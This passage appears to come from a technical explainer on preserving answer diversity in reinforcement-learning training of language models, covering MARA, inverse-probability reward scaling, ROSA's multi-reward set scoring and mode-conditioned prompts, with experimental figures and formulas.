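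In the earlier experiment where a model had to pick 1 or 2 at random, many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often. The results on open-ended questions were less clear. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA gave an average of 4.14 functionally distinct answers per question, compared with 3.96 under GRPO and 4.01 before training. It also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model it had not trained on, but the sentence embeddings of its answers were slightly closer together (a distance of 0.186, against 0.193 for GRPO).

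MARA equalises the probabilities of individual outputs rather than of kinds of output. If a problem has 1,000 acceptable wordings of an algebraic proof and ten of a geometric one, making every wording equally likely gives the algebraic method 99% of the total probability. An experiment on designing drug molecules fits this pattern. On one task, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but they covered fewer structural groups (59 against 67). The number of groups varied considerably between runs, however.

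### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues, who showed how the likelier of two equally good outcomes pulls ahead, propose removing its advantage. An outcome's average update is proportional to its probability, so they divide its reward by that probability. In their idealised model, training then settles where

π(o) = r(o) / Σ r(o′)

This method is called inverse-probability scaling. If every correct outcome earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, the correct outcomes end up equally likely and the wrong ones disappear. With graded rewards, mediocre outcomes keep some of the probability. The four answers would have probabilities of 26%, 26%, 10% and 38%, for a true value of 0.55. The target distribution also depends on where zero sits on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward would leave their ranking unchanged but make the target more even, and negative rewards could produce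 a target that isn't a valid probability distribution.

In practice, the trainer estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. If a group of eight contains seven A's and one B, each A's reward is multiplied by 8/7 and B's by 8. The multiplier can't exceed the group size, so an outcome with a true probability of 0.1% gets a multiplier of 8 when it appears, instead of the theoretical 1,000. The trainer must also recognise when two outputs are the same outcome. This is easy for numerical answers, but if every essay in a group counts as unique, they all get the same multiplier and the scaling has no effect.

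In one test, an agent moved through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, and the goal was to end at each point with probability proportional to its reward. GRPO with an entropy bonus went mostly to one region, and its distribution of endpoints was at a distance of 0.028 from the target. With the scaling, the agent reached all four regions and the distance fell to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 such regions, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The scaling also reportedly reduced collapse in language-model and molecule-design tasks, with performance at least as good as the baseline's.

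### Rewarding a set of answers under several rewards

Someone who asks for a good proof may want a short one or one with every step explained. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues treat variety as a sensible response to this kind of uncertainty. Their method, ROSA, replaces the single reward with several possible reward functions, each with a probability. It samples n answers, takes the best score in the set under each reward function, and averages those scores.

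Suppose one reward function gives 1 only for answer A, another gives 1 only for answer B, and the two are equally probable. A set of two samples scores 1 if it includes the rewarded answer. A policy that always outputs A scores 0.5 on average. A policy that outputs each answer half the time has a 75% chance of including the rewarded one, so it averages 0.75, the highest possible. Adding wrong answers would only lower this. If a single reward function rewarded both A and B, always outputting A would score 1, and varying the answers would not raise the score. The variety comes from combining several reward functions with a score for the whole set.

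To compute the update, the method credits each answer with the amount the best score would fall without it. In a set of two A's and one B, removing either A changes nothing because the other remains. Only B earns credit, so the next update makes B more likely.

If the reward functions are not equally probable, a formula predicts the optimal mix. Let wᵢ be the probability of the reward function that pays only for answer i. Then

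pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) wᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / Σ wⱼ^(−1/(n−1))

where the policy uses only the k answers with the most probable reward functions, and k is as large as it can be while every pᵢ stays positive. With probabilities of 80% and 20% and two samples, the policy gives the two answers 80% and 20% of the time. With eight samples, the split is 55% to 45%.

The same effect can make an exploit more likely as the number of samples grows. Suppose 45% of the probability is on a reward function that rewards A, 45% on one that rewards B, and 10% on a faulty one that rewards D. With two samples, the optimal policy splits evenly between A and B and never gives D. With eight, it gives D 23% of the time, because a larger set can include an answer that only an unlikely reward function rewards.

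In an experiment on mathematics problems, each of four reward functions rewarded correct answers within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges without losing accuracy. In another experiment, eight judges each had a target answer for every problem, and the number of judges with the correct target was six, three or one, depending on the version. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with ROSA did better than models trained on the judges' average score or on more cautious combinations of the scores. The main drawback is that someone has to supply the reward functions and their probabilities. The answers in the first experiment varied in length because the researchers had specified the length ranges, so the result is not evidence that ROSA would also produce varied methods of proof.

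### Training separate modes

A trainer who can name the kinds of answer worth keeping can request one of them in the prompt. In mode-conditioned training, each problem comes with a label such as "algebraic" or "geometric", and the trainer compares answers only with others that have the same label. Training may still narrow each kind to a single proof, but if the policy follows the labels, one kind can't displace the other, because the trainer chooses how often each label appears. The policy can also learn to ignore the labels and use the same method for both, so the reward has to depend on whether the answer matches its label.

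Hu and colleagues added random seed numbers to prompts, as described in the discussion of the entropy bonus. This is a version of the same idea that doesn't need named kinds. The model has to find its own use for each number, and the trainer can't decide in advance what will differ.

Wang and colleagues used named perspectives, but combined them in one answer. They had each model invent people with conflicting views on a question, reason from each person's position, and join three of these passages into a single chain of reasoning. Fine-tuning on 2,700 such examples raised the number of distinct opinions per answer from 1 to 1.91 on the questions about different countries. Ordinary reinforcement learning then reduced it to 1.73, whereas training with their diversity reward raised it to 2.07. Accuracy improved by 10.6 percentage points overall, of which they estimate that 7.5 came from fine-tuning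 and 3.1 from reinforcement learning with the diversity reward.
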